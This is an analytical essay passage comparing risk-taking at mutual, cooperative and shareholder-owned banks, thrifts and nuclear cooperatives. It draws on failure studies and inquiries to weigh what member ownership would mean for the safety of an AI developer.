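Banks provide the best test of whether member-owned firms take fewer risks than shareholder-owned ones, because the two kinds have done the same business side by side for well over a century. The cleanest comparison is between American thrifts, which take in savings and lend mostly on homes. Mutual thrifts belong to their depositors, and stock thrifts belong to shareholders. Both operate under the same regulations and differ only in their governance and in the limits on a mutual's ability to raise outside capital.

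### American thrifts in the housing bust

*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) followed 1,160 thrifts from the end of 2006 to the end of 2013, which included the collapse in house prices and the financial crisis. All of them had less than $10 billion in assets and had been open for at least five years. Seventeen of the 743 mutuals failed (2.3 percent), compared with 48 of the 417 stock thrifts (11.5 percent).

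Balla and colleagues found that mutual thrifts failed less often than stock thrifts even after controlling for each thrift's finances at the end of 2006 and for the later rise in unemployment and fall in house prices in its home state. They used these controls because the stock thrifts may have been in worse shape before the crisis or in states that it hit harder. For an otherwise average thrift, the estimates imply a failure rate of about 4.6 percent under shareholder ownership and 1.7 percent under mutual ownership.

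The other factors therefore account for much of the raw gap, but some of them are choices the thrifts made. Loans to property developers were the only type of lending that predicted failure. Ordinary home mortgages did not, even though this was a housing crisis. Sixteen percent of the stock thrifts had more than a fifth of their assets in developer loans, compared with 2 percent of the mutuals, and about a quarter of these heavy lenders failed. If ownership affects how much a thrift lends to developers, then holding that lending constant hides part of the effect of ownership.

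Balla and colleagues also compared how mutual and stock thrifts behaved during the boom of 2001 to 2006. Mutuals increased the share of their assets in developer loans by 1.8 percentage points less than stock thrifts did, when the average increase was 2.6 points. They also grew more slowly and relied less on deposits bought through brokers, which have long been associated with bank risk. These comparisons cover only thrifts that survived the boom, and more than a third of the stock thrifts disappeared during it, nearly all through mergers. Correcting for the disappearances did not change the results for developer loans or growth, but it removed the mutuals' advantage on an estimate of how far a thrift is from insolvency.

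The main rival explanation for mutuals' safety is capital. A mutual has no shares to sell, so it has traditionally had to build capital from past profits. Mutuals may have been safe because they held more capital, or because they could not raise the money to be reckless. In 2006 capital averaged 13.0 percent of assets at mutuals and 10.5 percent at stock thrifts. The estimates above allow for that difference.

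Hybrid thrifts help with the other possibility. Since 1987, American law has let a mutual thrift sell a minority stake to outside investors through a holding company that its depositors still control. Sixty-seven thrifts in the sample had done so. The typical hybrid had grown by 21 percent in the three years before the crisis, compared with 8 percent for mutuals as a whole and 25 percent for stock thrifts. One of the 67 failed, whereas about eight would have failed at the stock thrifts' rate.

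This is encouraging for a member-owned AI developer, which would need outside money. However, 67 thrifts is a small sample, and Balla and colleagues point out that the hybrid form can make a mutual behave more like a stock thrift, because a hybrid can pay dividends instead of keeping earnings for its depositors, and can pay its managers in shares. The investors in these thrifts also accepted a minority stake, which investors who supplied most of the money for a frontier training run might refuse.

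### Careful managers and absent members

Balla and colleagues attribute the mutuals' caution to their managers' position rather than their members' wishes. Depositors typically do not vote, or they sign their votes over to management. No outsider can take over a mutual by buying its shares. In some mutual savings banks the trustees choose their own successors, so depositors have a claim on the earnings but no vote. A manager in this position has a secure salary as long as the thrift survives and gains little if a gamble pays off. Economists have mostly accused such managers of overpaying themselves and wasting money, not of recklessness.

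Mutual thrifts are prone to capture and weakly accountable, which seems to be part of why they are safe. Their record is therefore only weak evidence that members with real power would vote for caution.

Deposit insurance could give a thrift's shareholders a reason to favor a bet that loses money on average. If a thrift has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $90 million, its shareholders' stake is worth $10 million. A bet that is equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $30 million would lose the thrift $5 million on average. But the shareholders' stake would become either $30 million or nothing, which is $15 million on average. The government insurer would cover the depositors' losses.

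If the depositors owned this thrift and had no insurance, they would refuse the bet, because their $100 million would become $95 million on average. With insurance, they would end up with either $120 million or $90 million. The average is $105 million, so they would gain $5 million, as shareholders would, and the insurer would lose $10 million on average. The insurer is in the same position as people outside an AI developer who would bear the losses from its mistakes without having any say in them.

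A policy change in 1989 shows that the prospect of a government rescue affected risk-taking more at stock-owned thrifts than at mutuals. Until then, the federal insurer of savings and loan associations, the largest group of thrifts, often gave failed ones money to stay open. The agency that replaced it could at first only close or sell them. Sharma (2022), in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, compared how stock and mutual associations responded. Stock associations moved money into safe securities and away from loans on apartment buildings, though their loans to developers rose slightly. Mutuals changed little because they had not been taking large risks. Sharma estimates that the stock associations would have lent another $2.14 billion if rescues had remained possible.

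The reform made shareholder-owned firms behave more like the mutuals without changing who owned them. Making AI developers' investors pay for the harm their models cause might have a similar effect, as long as the developer had enough money to pay.

### Credit unions and subprime mortgages

A credit union is a nonprofit bank that belongs to its customers, who usually share an employer, a town or a church. *Credit Union and Bank Subprime Lending in the Great Recession* (Li and van Rijn, 2024) reports that 23.6 percent of commercial banks' new mortgages in 2006 were subprime, meaning unusually risky, compared with 3.6 percent of credit unions'.

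Two years earlier the figures had been 9.7 percent for banks and 3.6 percent for credit unions (van Rijn 2020, *Safe Bet*). The banks' share therefore rose by 13.9 percentage points during the last years of the boom, while the credit unions' share did not rise. Comparing the change in one group with the change in another is the basis of a difference-in-differences design. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between banks and credit unions, such as a habit of serving different towns, but not the effect of a difference that matters only in a boom. If banks could more easily raise money to expand when house prices were rising, for example, the method would wrongly count that as an effect of ownership.

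Li and van Rijn therefore also controlled for the lenders' size, mix of loans, earnings, capital and how many mortgages they sold to investors, as well as house prices and the economy in each state. The data covered almost 6,500 banks and 2,500 credit unions over 14 years, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Lending practices of banks and credit unions before and during the Great Recession*. With these controls, banks still did about five times as much subprime lending as credit unions. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and van Rijn also found that banks were about two and a half times as likely to fail as credit unions.

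Van Rijn's measure of risk is open to question. It counts a mortgage as subprime if its interest rate was more than three percentage points above the rate on a comparable government bond. Credit unions typically charge less than banks, so a risky borrower might take out a "subprime" loan at a bank and an ordinary one at a credit union. But the loans also performed differently, and in 2009 borrowers were behind on 7.25 percent of the mortgages that banks still held and 1.97 percent of those that credit unions held. The banks had sold a much larger share of their mortgages to investors, so many of their worst loans do not appear in these figures.

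*Consumer Finance Outcomes of Banking with Credit Unions* (Shahidinejad, 2024) found that borrowing from a credit union rather than a bank led to fewer missed mortgage payments and higher credit scores. These results seem to depend on the lender as well as the borrower. Careful people may prefer credit unions, but the two groups of borrowers looked much alike in their individual credit reports, and the study used a statistical method intended to remove differences that the reports do not show.

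Van Rijn, then an economist for the credit unions' trade association, attributes credit unions' lower risk-taking to their cooperative structure and the way they pay their executives. About 23 percent of a community bank chief executive's pay depended on performance, compared with 7 percent at credit unions. An investor-owned company could also tie less of its executives' pay to performance. An AI developer that stopped paying its executives in stock would remove one of their reasons to hurry a launch, whoever owned the company.

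Credit unions also lent more steadily after the crash. Cororaton (2018), in *Banking on the Firm Objective*, found that their lending grew by 15 percentage points more than that of commercial banks after the recession, even among lenders in the same local markets with similar losses. They accepted lower profit margins to do this. Their caution in the boom was therefore not a general reluctance to lend.

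Over a longer period, the credit unions' advantage is less clear. *Did Residential Mortgages Help Banks and Hurt Credit Unions* (Wilcox 2013) reports annual failure rates for American banks and credit unions from 1981 to 2011. In the calm years from 1994 to 2007, 0.18 percent of credit unions and 0.05 percent of banks failed each year. From 2008 to 2011, the rates rose to 0.26 percent for credit unions and 1.28 percent for banks. Over the whole period the averages were close, at 0.44 percent for credit unions and 0.52 percent for banks.

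Most credit unions that failed were tiny. Among institutions with between $100 million and $1 billion in assets, 0.11 percent of credit unions failed in an average year, compared with 0.45 percent of banks. From 1971 to 2011, the government's insurance funds lost an average of 0.02 percent of insured deposits a year on credit unions and 0.08 percent on banks. Wilcox's figures leave out the corporate credit unions, which serve other credit unions and some of which took ruinous risks before the crisis.

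The pattern suggests that small credit unions fail one at a time, often for ordinary reasons such as poor records, whereas banks tend to fail together, which does more damage to everyone else. If AI developers all cut the same safety tests because their rivals had, a member-owned developer that did not follow them would be valuable even if it was no better run in normal times.

### Measuring distance from failure

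Failures are too rare in most countries for a comparison like the one among American thrifts. Researchers instead often use the z-score, which estimates how far a bank is from running out of capital:

*z* = (*k* + *μ*) / *σ*

Here *k* is the bank's equity as a percentage of its assets, *μ* is its average annual return on assets, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that return, a measure of how much it varies from year to year. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the return would have to fall below its average to wipe out the bank's equity.

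A hypothetical cooperative bank has equity of 8 percent, an average return of 0.5 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Its z-score is (8 + 0.5) / 0.4 = 21.25. A hypothetical commercial bank with equity of 9 percent, an average return of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points has a z-score of (9 + 1) / 0.8 = 12.5. The commercial bank has more capital and higher profits, but its profits vary so much more that it is closer to failure. If the averages and standard deviations are correct, the probability of losing all the equity in a year is at most 1/*z*², whatever the pattern of returns. This limit is 0.22 percent for the cooperative and 0.64 percent for the commercial bank.

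Hesse and Čihák (2007), in *Cooperative Banks and Financial Stability*, calculated z-scores for 16,577 banks in 29 mostly rich countries from 1994 to 2004. Their averages resemble the invented example:

| | Commercial banks | Cooperative banks | Savings banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, percent of assets | 11.21 | 6.84 | 7.99 |
| Return on assets, percent | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of return, percentage points | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
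| Average z-score | 46.5 | 56.9 | 55.4 |

(The last row averages the banks' individual scores, so it does not follow from the rows above it.)

Cooperative banks were still more stable than commercial banks after Hesse and Čihák controlled for size, type of business, costs and national economic conditions. The difference was clearest among small banks. Among large banks, it was strong in countries that used the euro but disappeared in the full sample.

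Savings banks scored almost as well as cooperatives, although many of them are public or charitable bodies without voting members. Removing shareholders who want the highest possible profit may therefore matter more than giving customers a vote. If so, nonprofit control could also limit risk-taking by AI developers, which would weaken the case for member ownership in particular.

Hesse and Čihák think cooperative banks have steadier profits because their members absorb some of the shocks. The bank passes most of its gains on to members through better interest rates in good years, then offers them worse rates and keeps more of the money in bad years. An AI cooperative could do the same with its prices, which would help it survive a fall in revenue without rushing out a new product. Changing members' prices could not absorb harm to non-members, such as a cyberattack on a hospital outside the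 cooperative.

Cooperative banks also affect their competitors. In most of Hesse and Čihák's estimates, the average bank was more stable in systems where cooperatives had a larger market share. But commercial banks that were already weak became weaker. Hesse and Čihák suggest that cooperatives took much of the steady household business and pushed these banks into more volatile business. A cautious AI developer might likewise win hospitals and schools as customers and leave its weaker rivals to depend on riskier uses of their models. The net effect on public safety would depend on how dangerous those uses were.

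The z-score relies on past results, a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. A bank that earns exactly 1 percent a year, but has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 10 years without a loss. If it does, its measured standard deviation will be zero and its z-score infinite. A developer whose models had never caused a disaster would look equally safe on such a measure, whether it had been careful or lucky.

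### When a mutual becomes a company

Conversions also allow researchers to compare the same institution under both forms of ownership. *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) studied American savings and loan associations between 1982 and 1988. Profits varied more at stock associations than at mutuals. When mutuals converted to stock ownership, they put more money into risky assets and their profits became more variable.

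A companion article, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It eventually failed, after making large payments to its controlling shareholders. The other remained a mutual and did not adopt such a strategy.

Managers who already wanted to take risks had more reason to convert their thrifts to stock ownership. Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found signs of this in a 1992 study of New England, where 128 of 468 thrifts converted after the start of 1983. The savings banks that would convert in 1986 and 1987 already had more money in risky loans than the others in 1983, and the difference grew after they converted. The gap therefore partly reflects the kind of manager who converts, though conversion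 itself also seems to have contributed.

Converting from mutual to shareholder ownership brought thrifts new capital, which should have made them safer, but the results were poor for almost everyone. By 1988 the converted savings banks had equity of 10.6 percent of assets, compared with 8.7 percent at the mutuals. They lent the new money out quickly, much of it for construction and apartment buildings, and in 1990 they lost 2.1 percent of their loans while the mutuals lost 0.8 percent. Of all the thrifts open in 1983, 11 percent of those with shareholders failed, compared with 4 percent of the mutuals. A large capital reserve does not protect a firm whose owners gamble with it, so ample funding is a weak reason to expect an AI developer to be careful.

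Simons thinks managers converted partly to get rich. When a mutual sells its first shares, the buyers get a claim on both the money they pay in and the capital that earlier depositors built up, because no existing shareholder owns that capital. In her example, a thrift that already has capital worth $5 a share sells shares at $10 each, so each new share has $15 of capital behind it. Depositors had the first right to buy, but fewer than 5 percent of them did. Managers and directors bought about 20 percent of the shares. For thrifts that converted in 1986, the average share price had risen 62 percent by March 1987, but most of that gain was gone a year later.

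Managers of a successful AI cooperative would have much more to gain from converting it to investor ownership. The cooperative might own models worth hundreds of billions of dollars that no individual member could sell, and its managers would know the models' value better than most members. If members could approve a conversion by an ordinary vote, any caution that came from member ownership might last only until the developer became valuable. Rules that prevented anyone from taking the accumulated capital would remove much of the incentive to convert.

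Britain's building societies, mutuals that finance home purchases, began converting into listed banks in 1989, and several of the largest followed in 1997. Northern Rock, one of the 1997 group, borrowed heavily in financial markets to grow. Depositors ran on it in 2007, and the government nationalized it in 2008. Bradford & Bingley, which converted in 2000, collapsed later in 2008. These cases fit Esty's findings, but the Dunfermline Building Society, which remained a mutual, also failed in 2009 after lending on commercial property.

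Hesse and Čihák report a z-score of 70.9 for Britain's cooperative banks and 28.3 for its commercial banks, a wider gap in the mutuals' favor than in their international averages. They also cite earlier research by Valnek, which found that building societies earned higher returns than commercial banks even before adjusting for risk. British mutuals therefore did not always have to give up profit to be safe.

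### Ownership, rules and choice of business

Most comparisons of credit unions with banks mix the effects of ownership and regulation. American law limits how much credit unions can lend to businesses and exempts them from federal income tax. Either rule could make credit unions look more cautious than their members or managers are. The thrift studies largely avoid this problem, so their results deserve more weight than the much larger gap in subprime lending.

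Regulators can also reduce the difference in risk-taking between ownership forms. *The impact of regulatory changes on the risk taking behavior*, a study of New York savings banks from 1986 to 1991, found that banks with shareholders borrowed more, grew faster and took more risk with their loans than mutual ones. Closer supervision after 1988 seems to have limited risk-taking in the state.

Choice of business is harder to separate from ownership. According to Wilcox, a 1994 study by Hermalin and Wallace found that stock thrifts failed more often than mutuals overall but less often than mutuals with the same mix of assets. This suggests that stock thrifts ran a given business better but chose riskier ones. Balla and colleagues found an advantage for mutuals even after allowing for the mix of loans. The two studies therefore agree that mutuals choose safer business but disagree on whether they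 are safer when they do the same business. For an AI developer, the choice of business would include whether to build the most powerful models.

A bank's legal label may also be a poor guide to how it operates. *Alternative classifications of Italian banks* (Catturani and Dalpiaz, 2017) sorted 509 Italian banks in several ways and compared their z-scores between 2005 and 2013. Italy has two kinds of cooperative bank. Credit cooperative banks are mostly small and local, while *banche popolari*, or people's banks, range from small lenders to large groups that operate much like commercial banks. Under the official labels, only the people's banks were clearly more stable than the rest.

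When Catturani and Dalpiaz pooled the two kinds of cooperative, member ownership was associated with greater stability, and belonging to one of Italy's five largest banking groups was associated with less. Being an independent local bank made no statistically significant difference. The results support an effect of ownership but suggest that a cooperative inside a big banking group may become less cautious. Here too, the rules differ by form, since credit cooperative banks must put 70 percent of their profits into reserves and other banks only 5 percent.

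The breadth of membership also seems to affect risk. American credit unions that serve a whole community or several groups run a higher risk of bankruptcy than those whose members share a single employer or association, although the difference shrinks as credit unions grow. An AI developer owned by the general public would have about the broadest membership possible.

Cautious institutions may not keep their market share under competition. According to Wilcox, mutual thrifts held 26.4 percent of the assets of American banks, thrifts and credit unions in 1965, but 1.3 percent in 2005. He describes a theory by the economist Eric Rasmusen that helps explain the decline. Before the government insured deposits, savers had a reason to prefer mutuals, which failed less often from the 19th century through the Great Depression. Insurance removed that reason by making deposits equally safe at every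 bank. Mutual thrifts also lost their tax exemption in stages, while credit unions kept theirs, and the credit unions' share grew from 1.9 percent in 1965 to 6.5 percent in 2011.

Mutual life insurers lost their monopoly on whole life policies in a similar way, after states began regulating insurers' reserves. If government testing reassured AI users the way deposit insurance reassured savers, a member-owned developer would need some advantage other than safety to keep its customers.

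### Losses to members and losses to strangers

When a bank fails, its owners, depositors and deposit insurer bear most of the losses, and its managers usually lose their jobs. A mutual's members and managers therefore have good reasons of their own to avoid failure. The same reasons would apply to an AI accident that could destroy the developer, such as the theft of its most valuable model or a lawsuit larger than its assets. For such dangers, the banking studies support a modest expectation that a member-owned developer would take fewer risks than a shareholder-owned one.

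The evidence from lenders gives less support for cooperative ownership when an AI developer would survive the harm it causes and other people would suffer. Subprime lending hurt outsiders because waves of foreclosures and bank failures damaged the wider economy, and credit unions spared them some of this harm by making fewer such loans. But a bad mortgage also hurts the member who takes it out, so the same decision protected both members and the public. An AI developer faces a similar decision when its model gives dangerous medical advice, since its own users would be the first to suffer. Caution on members' behalf would not protect people who have never used the model if it helps a criminal break into their computers.

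Even the modest expectation depends on conditions that AI developers do not share. Every thrift in these studies worked under government examiners, minimum capital requirements and an insurer with the power to close it. The studies measure the effect of ownership under that supervision, so they cannot be used to predict how mutuals would behave without it.

Mutual thrifts also stayed safe partly by growing slowly. A bank can survive for decades with a stable share of a local market because its customers do not need it to have the best technology. A frontier developer that grew at the pace of a mutual thrift would soon fall behind the frontier. It might still be a safe and useful company, but other developers would decide when to train and release the most dangerous models.

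## Cases in which cooperatives took ruinous risks

The failure rates of banks and credit unions exclude the corporate credit unions, where the American credit union system suffered its largest losses of the financial crisis. A corporate credit union is a cooperative whose members are ordinary credit unions. It holds their spare cash, lends to them when they run short and processes their payments. Five of the 28 corporates, with 75 percent of the group's assets, failed between 2008 and mid-2011. GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2012), an audit for Congress, estimates the losses across the credit union system at $5 billion to $10 billion.

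### The credit unions' own wholesale bank

About 7,600 credit unions owned 26 retail corporate credit unions, which owned U.S. Central. Its job was to keep their cash safe and ready for withdrawal. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) regulates and insures credit unions. The NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of U.S. Central Federal Credit Union* (2010) describes how U.S. Central lost billions of dollars. In 2006 it began offering higher rates to attract more of its members' deposits, and it bought riskier mortgage securities to pay for those rates. Many of the underlying loans were subprime or "Alt-A", a grade between subprime and prime.

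In March 2006, U.S. Central's policy capped its holdings of privately issued mortgage securities at seven times its capital, and its traders had reached the cap. The board and a management committee raised the cap to eight times capital in April, and it rose to ten times later that year. Managers argued that the increase to ten would help the traders pay members better rates. In October the committee recorded in its minutes "prudent increases in risk in order to gain market share".

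U.S. Central held ten times its capital in these securities, so a 10 percent fall in their value would eliminate all its capital. At the end of 2008 their market value was $8.7 billion, about 40 percent below their recorded cost of $14.4 billion.

The committee discussed trouble in the subprime market as early as February 2007. Managers thought press reports exaggerated it, and they saw a chance to attract deposits from members who might otherwise have bought mortgage securities themselves. They also relied heavily on credit ratings, and 94 percent of the long-term holdings had the top rating in May 2007. Government examiners made the same mistake. That month they called U.S. Central's investment function conservative, and they did not formally ask it to reconsider its limits until 2008, when it could no longer sell most of the securities without a large loss.

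WesCorp, a large retail corporate credit union in California, had 74 percent of its portfolio in privately issued mortgage securities. According to Credit Union Times (2010), the inspector general blamed its managers for the concentration and the examiners for not dealing with it forcefully, and estimated the loss at $5.59 billion. CU Journal's *Inside The Failure Of WesCorp*, which draws on board minutes, found that directors rarely received hard numbers on lasting losses in the portfolio during the final year. The chief executive first discussed such losses with them on March 3, 2009, 17 days before the regulator seized both WesCorp and U.S. Central. International Business Times' *Seized credit union low-balled loss by $500 million* reports that the regulator found senior managers had been preparing to publish a loss more than $500 million below an outside estimate.

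The losses far exceeded the corporates' capital. The NCUA's insurance fund lent U.S. Central $3.7 billion in December 2008 and gave it $1 billion in capital the next month. The NCUA also guaranteed every deposit in the corporates and borrowed from the Treasury to cover losses. All credit unions had to repay that money through charges, including those whose corporates had been careful. The NCUA later recovered about $5 billion in settlements with banks that had sold or packaged the securities, which reduced the final cost.

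Members that were financial institutions did not prevent this. They saw the better rates immediately, but few of them examined the portfolio that carried the risk. Three of the other failed corporates had put from 30 to more than 40 percent of their assets into U.S. Central, so its losses spread to them. Software companies that jointly owned an AI developer might likewise notice a cheaper or more capable model at once and assume that somebody else had checked how it was tested.

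### The Co-operative Bank and Britannia

Britain's Co-operative Bank belonged to the Co-operative Group, a retailer with about 7.6 million members. In 2013 the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. *Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014), an inquiry that the bank and the Group commissioned, traced much of the shortfall to the bank's 2009 merger with the Britannia Building Society, a mutual.

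Britannia had assets of about £35 billion, compared with the bank's £15 billion. Half of its lending was safe mortgages to its members. The other half, which included subprime mortgages and loans on commercial property, earned 75 percent of Britannia's profits in the five years before the merger. It also funded most of the annual reward Britannia paid its members. Both Britannia and U.S. Central therefore took risks that funded benefits to members, contrary to what one would expect if member ownership reliably restrained risk.

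The bank's directors knew that some of Britannia's loans were risky, but they believed that managers had examined them properly. Kelly found that the examination of the riskiest part, a £3.7 billion book of corporate loans, had been cursory. The bank allowed £284 million for losses on these loans when it took them over, but by June 2013 it had written off £802 million. The regulator had put Britannia on a watchlist without telling it, and did not object to the merger.

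The merged bank then took on more than its managers could handle. In December 2011 it forecast that it would have £0.5 billion more capital than it needed in June 2013, but by then it was £1.9 billion short. A failed attempt to replace its computer systems contributed almost £300 million to the shortfall. By mid-2013 the bank had also set aside £269 million to compensate customers it had wrongly sold loan insurance. Meanwhile it pursued a deal to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, even after both of its experienced deputy chairs came to oppose it.

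The Group's board was poorly equipped to notice any of this. Fifteen of its 20 members had risen through area committees and regional boards, and none of the 15 had held a senior job in a bank. Myners (2014), in *Report of the Independent Governance Review*, found that they came from a pool of only about 35 eligible people. When the board did challenge the bank, it usually asked about cooperative values. Myners told a parliamentary inquiry that he had asked the elected directors to explain "cost of capital", roughly the return that a company must earn to satisfy those who finance it, and that nobody had volunteered (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014).

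In 2010 the Group chose Paul Flowers, an elected director without a banking career, to chair the bank, and the regulator approved him. The candidates it passed over included Rodney Baker-Bates, who had more than 40 years' experience in financial services. Kelly suggests that the panel gave great weight to having a champion of the cooperative movement, though it may also have hesitated because Baker-Bates had chaired Britannia and the bank's chief executive had already come from there.

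Bondholders paid most of the £1.5 billion by giving up debt in a restructuring. The Group agreed to contribute £333 million, and its stake in the bank fell from 100 to 30 percent. The members thus lost control of the bank, although ordinary members had never had a vote on the merger. The PRA (2015), Britain's banking supervisor, later censured the bank for flawed risk controls and for not being open with its regulators.

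### Federal loans for nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a cooperative that wants to build frontier AI. A nuclear plant takes years to build, costs billions before it earns anything, and can endanger its neighbors as well as ruin its creditors. Local electricity cooperatives in the rural United States often own a larger cooperative that generates their power. From the 1970s, the federal government guaranteed loans that let these generating cooperatives buy shares in nuclear plants. A government bank supplied much of the money, so no private lender had to judge whether the plants were a sound investment. The local cooperatives also signed long contracts to buy power from the generating cooperative, which made the loans look even safer.

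Wabash Valley, which served local cooperatives in Indiana, bought 17 percent of the Marble Hill plant. Like most American utilities at the time, it expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. In 1979 federal regulators stopped safety-related construction because of defects in the concrete. The owners abandoned the unfinished plant in 1984 after spending about $2.5 billion, 17 percent of which is $425 million. State regulators refused to let Wabash Valley charge its customers for a plant that had never produced power, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1985. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld a plan that left the members in control, although the government would not be repaid in full.

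Cajun Electric, which belonged to local cooperatives in Louisiana, bought 30 percent of the River Bend plant. River Bend began commercial operation in 1986, but it cost far more than planned. When Cajun filed for bankruptcy in 1994, it owed the federal government about $4 billion, some of it for coal plants. Higher power prices would have helped to repay the government, but Cajun's directors represented the local cooperatives that would have had to pay them. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld the appointment of an outside trustee to run Cajun because of such conflicts of interest. The sale of its coal plants in 2000 raised about $1 billion, and taxpayers bore most of the remaining loss.

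Both plants had a shareholder-owned utility as majority owner, so the two forms of ownership can be compared on the same project. Public Service Company of Indiana owned 83 percent of Marble Hill and came close to bankruptcy. Gulf States Utilities owned 70 percent of River Bend and struggled for years before a larger company, Entergy, took it over. Another shareholder-owned utility, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, went bankrupt in 1988 because of its Seabrook plant. Cooperative ownership therefore cannot explain why the utilities took these risks.

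Ownership did affect who bore the losses. Shareholders in the two majority owners lost much of the money they had invested. The generating cooperatives had very little capital of their own, so most of their losses passed to the government. An AI cooperative might finance a $10 billion training run with $500 million from its members and $9.5 billion in guaranteed loans. The members could lose at most 5 percent of the cost if the model failed commercially, but would get years of cheap access if it succeeded. They would have good reason to approve the project even if they thought it would probably fail.

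### TVO and power at cost

Finland's Teollisuuden Voima, or TVO, has run nuclear reactors since the late 1970s for the companies that own it. Its owners include paper manufacturers and energy companies, some of which hold their shares through other firms. TVO is legally a limited company, and its owners' votes depend on their shares. Economically it is close to a consumer cooperative, because its owners take its electricity at cost, in proportion to their shares, instead of receiving a profit.

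Each of TVO's owners must pay its share of the fixed costs, such as loan repayments and staff, even when the reactors are not running. Suppose these costs are €400 million a year and the reactors produce 10 million megawatt-hours, so the owners pay €40 per megawatt-hour. If a fault halves the output, they pay €80 per megawatt-hour and have to buy replacement power. The owners therefore have a strong reason to want the plant well maintained, but also to want it restarted quickly after a shutdown. Because they are committed to these payments, TVO's lenders can rely on the finances of large industrial companies as well as on the success of one reactor.

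TVO's third reactor, Olkiluoto 3, severely tested this arrangement. TVO ordered it in 2003 from the French company Areva and the German company Siemens for about €3 billion. It was due to start in 2009 but did not begin regular production until April 2023. TVO survived largely because it had agreed on a fixed price, so the suppliers had to absorb most of the overrun. In 2018 they also agreed to pay TVO €450 million in compensation for the delay. Areva's losses on the reactor were one reason the French state had to put billions of euros into the company, so TVO's owners avoided ruin partly at French taxpayers' expense.

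An AI cooperative that bought a finished model from a supplier could copy this contract. A cooperative that trained its own models would have nobody else to absorb cost overruns, but its members could commit to covering fixed costs, as the owners did. They would then have to pay for a failed training run, whereas the members of Wabash Valley and Cajun could leave much of the loss to the government.

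TVO's safety record is good. Its two older reactors have been among the most reliable in the world, and none of its reactors has had an accident that harmed the public. In December 2020, radiation rose inside a steam system at one of the older reactors, which shut itself down, and no radioactive material escaped. During the construction of Olkiluoto 3, however, the Finnish nuclear regulator found that the plant's base contained poor-quality concrete and that some subcontractors had no nuclear experience. It concluded that TVO and its supplier had not made safety requirements clear enough to the subcontractors.

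It is hard to credit the form of ownership for the owners' patience, because TVO could not load fuel into the new reactor without the regulator's permission, however much its owners wanted the electricity. A single reassuring record is also too little evidence that they would have been as patient if the decision had been theirs alone. AI developers owned by their customers would need a comparable outside check, particularly where a delay would cost the customers money and an accident would mostly hurt other people.

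### Would a shareholder company have failed too?

Guaranteed credit explains the nuclear losses much better than the banking ones. The Co-operative Bank's bondholders had no guarantee and lost money. The government did not guarantee all deposits in the corporate credit unions until January 2009, by which time most of the damage had been done. TVO borrowed about €600 million under a French export guarantee without taking a ruinous risk. Guarantees are most dangerous when owners have little of their own money at stake, in shareholder companies as well as cooperatives.

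Cooperatives are more exposed to this danger, and find it harder to recover from a mistake, because they rely on retained earnings and debt instead of selling shares. Kelly points out that the Co-operative Bank could not raise capital in the stock market and should therefore have guarded what it had with special care. A shareholder-owned bank in the same position could have asked investors for more, though they might have refused.

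Without a share price, a cooperative also lacks the warnings that stock analysts can give. Analysts did not study the Co-operative Bank as they would a listed one, and Kelly observes that when the Group neglected to scrutinize the bank, only the regulator was left to do it. This weakness of cooperative ownership would matter for an AI developer whose members know little about the technology. But scrutiny by analysts is a limited safeguard. They followed many of the banks that failed in 2008, and their forecasts concerned profits. They would have even less reason to look for dangers to people outside the company.

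Institutional members can help or hurt a cooperative. TVO's owners are large buyers with industry experience and their own money at risk, while the owners of U.S. Central were smaller financial cooperatives that competed for deposits and often relied on U.S. Central's expertise. Each added layer also put another board between the household depositor and the people buying the securities. Shareholder companies have similar chains, since pension funds and asset managers vote on behalf of millions of savers. An AI cooperative made up of other cooperatives would probably share U.S. Central's problem unless each layer had the staff and access to check the one above it.

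The shortage of expert directors is more closely connected to cooperative ownership, because members usually elect directors from among themselves. The Co-operative Group made the shortage worse by requiring candidates to serve for years on lower boards first. Kelly blames this system rather than the cooperative ideal. He contrasts the Group with Tesco and Sainsbury's, supermarket companies that also owned banks but had experienced bankers on their main boards and clear rules about what the parent company could decide.

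Shareholders can also choose unsuitable directors. The economist John Kay sat on the board of Halifax, a large building society, before and after it converted to shareholder ownership in 1997. In *The Co-op's mistake was to detach responsibility from power*, he recalls feeling no more accountable to the shareholders than he had to the members. Halifax later became part of HBOS, which needed a rescue in 2008. A parliamentary commission found that HBOS's outside directors had also lacked the banking expertise to understand its risks.

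Myners proposed replacing the Group's elected directors with professionals, overseen by a council of about 100 elected members. In the University of Warwick's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*, John Thanassoulis, a professor at its business school, objects that without members on the board, the independent directors would be "almost unassailable". An AI developer's board faces the same dilemma, because directors who can judge a safety test will often come from the AI industry and share its assumptions, while directors who represent the public may not recognize a bad test. Reserving seats for both groups would help only if the experts could not be outvoted, as the Co-operative Bank's deputy chairs effectively were.

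### Learning from failures alone

An inquiry starts with a disaster and works backward, so it can show in detail how the disaster happened but not how likely it was. Suppose 9 of 10 failed cooperatives had inexpert directors. That would strongly suggest that inexpert directors raise the risk of failure if only 2 of 10 successful cooperatives had them, but would mean very little if 9 of 10 did. Hindsight also makes U.S. Central's managers look foolish for trusting the ratings, though their examiners and much of the financial industry trusted the same ratings.

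GAO's audit partly solves this problem by comparing the failed corporates with the survivors. At the end of 2007, the five that failed had between 31 and 74 percent of their assets in privately issued mortgage securities. Of the 23 survivors, 10 had only 1 to 19 percent of their assets in such securities, and the other 13 held none. All 28 were cooperatives of much the same kind, so cooperative ownership cannot explain why some failed and others did not. They differed in how heavily they had invested in these securities. The comparison does not show whether shareholder-owned firms would have invested more or less heavily, which requires the kind of evidence available for thrifts.

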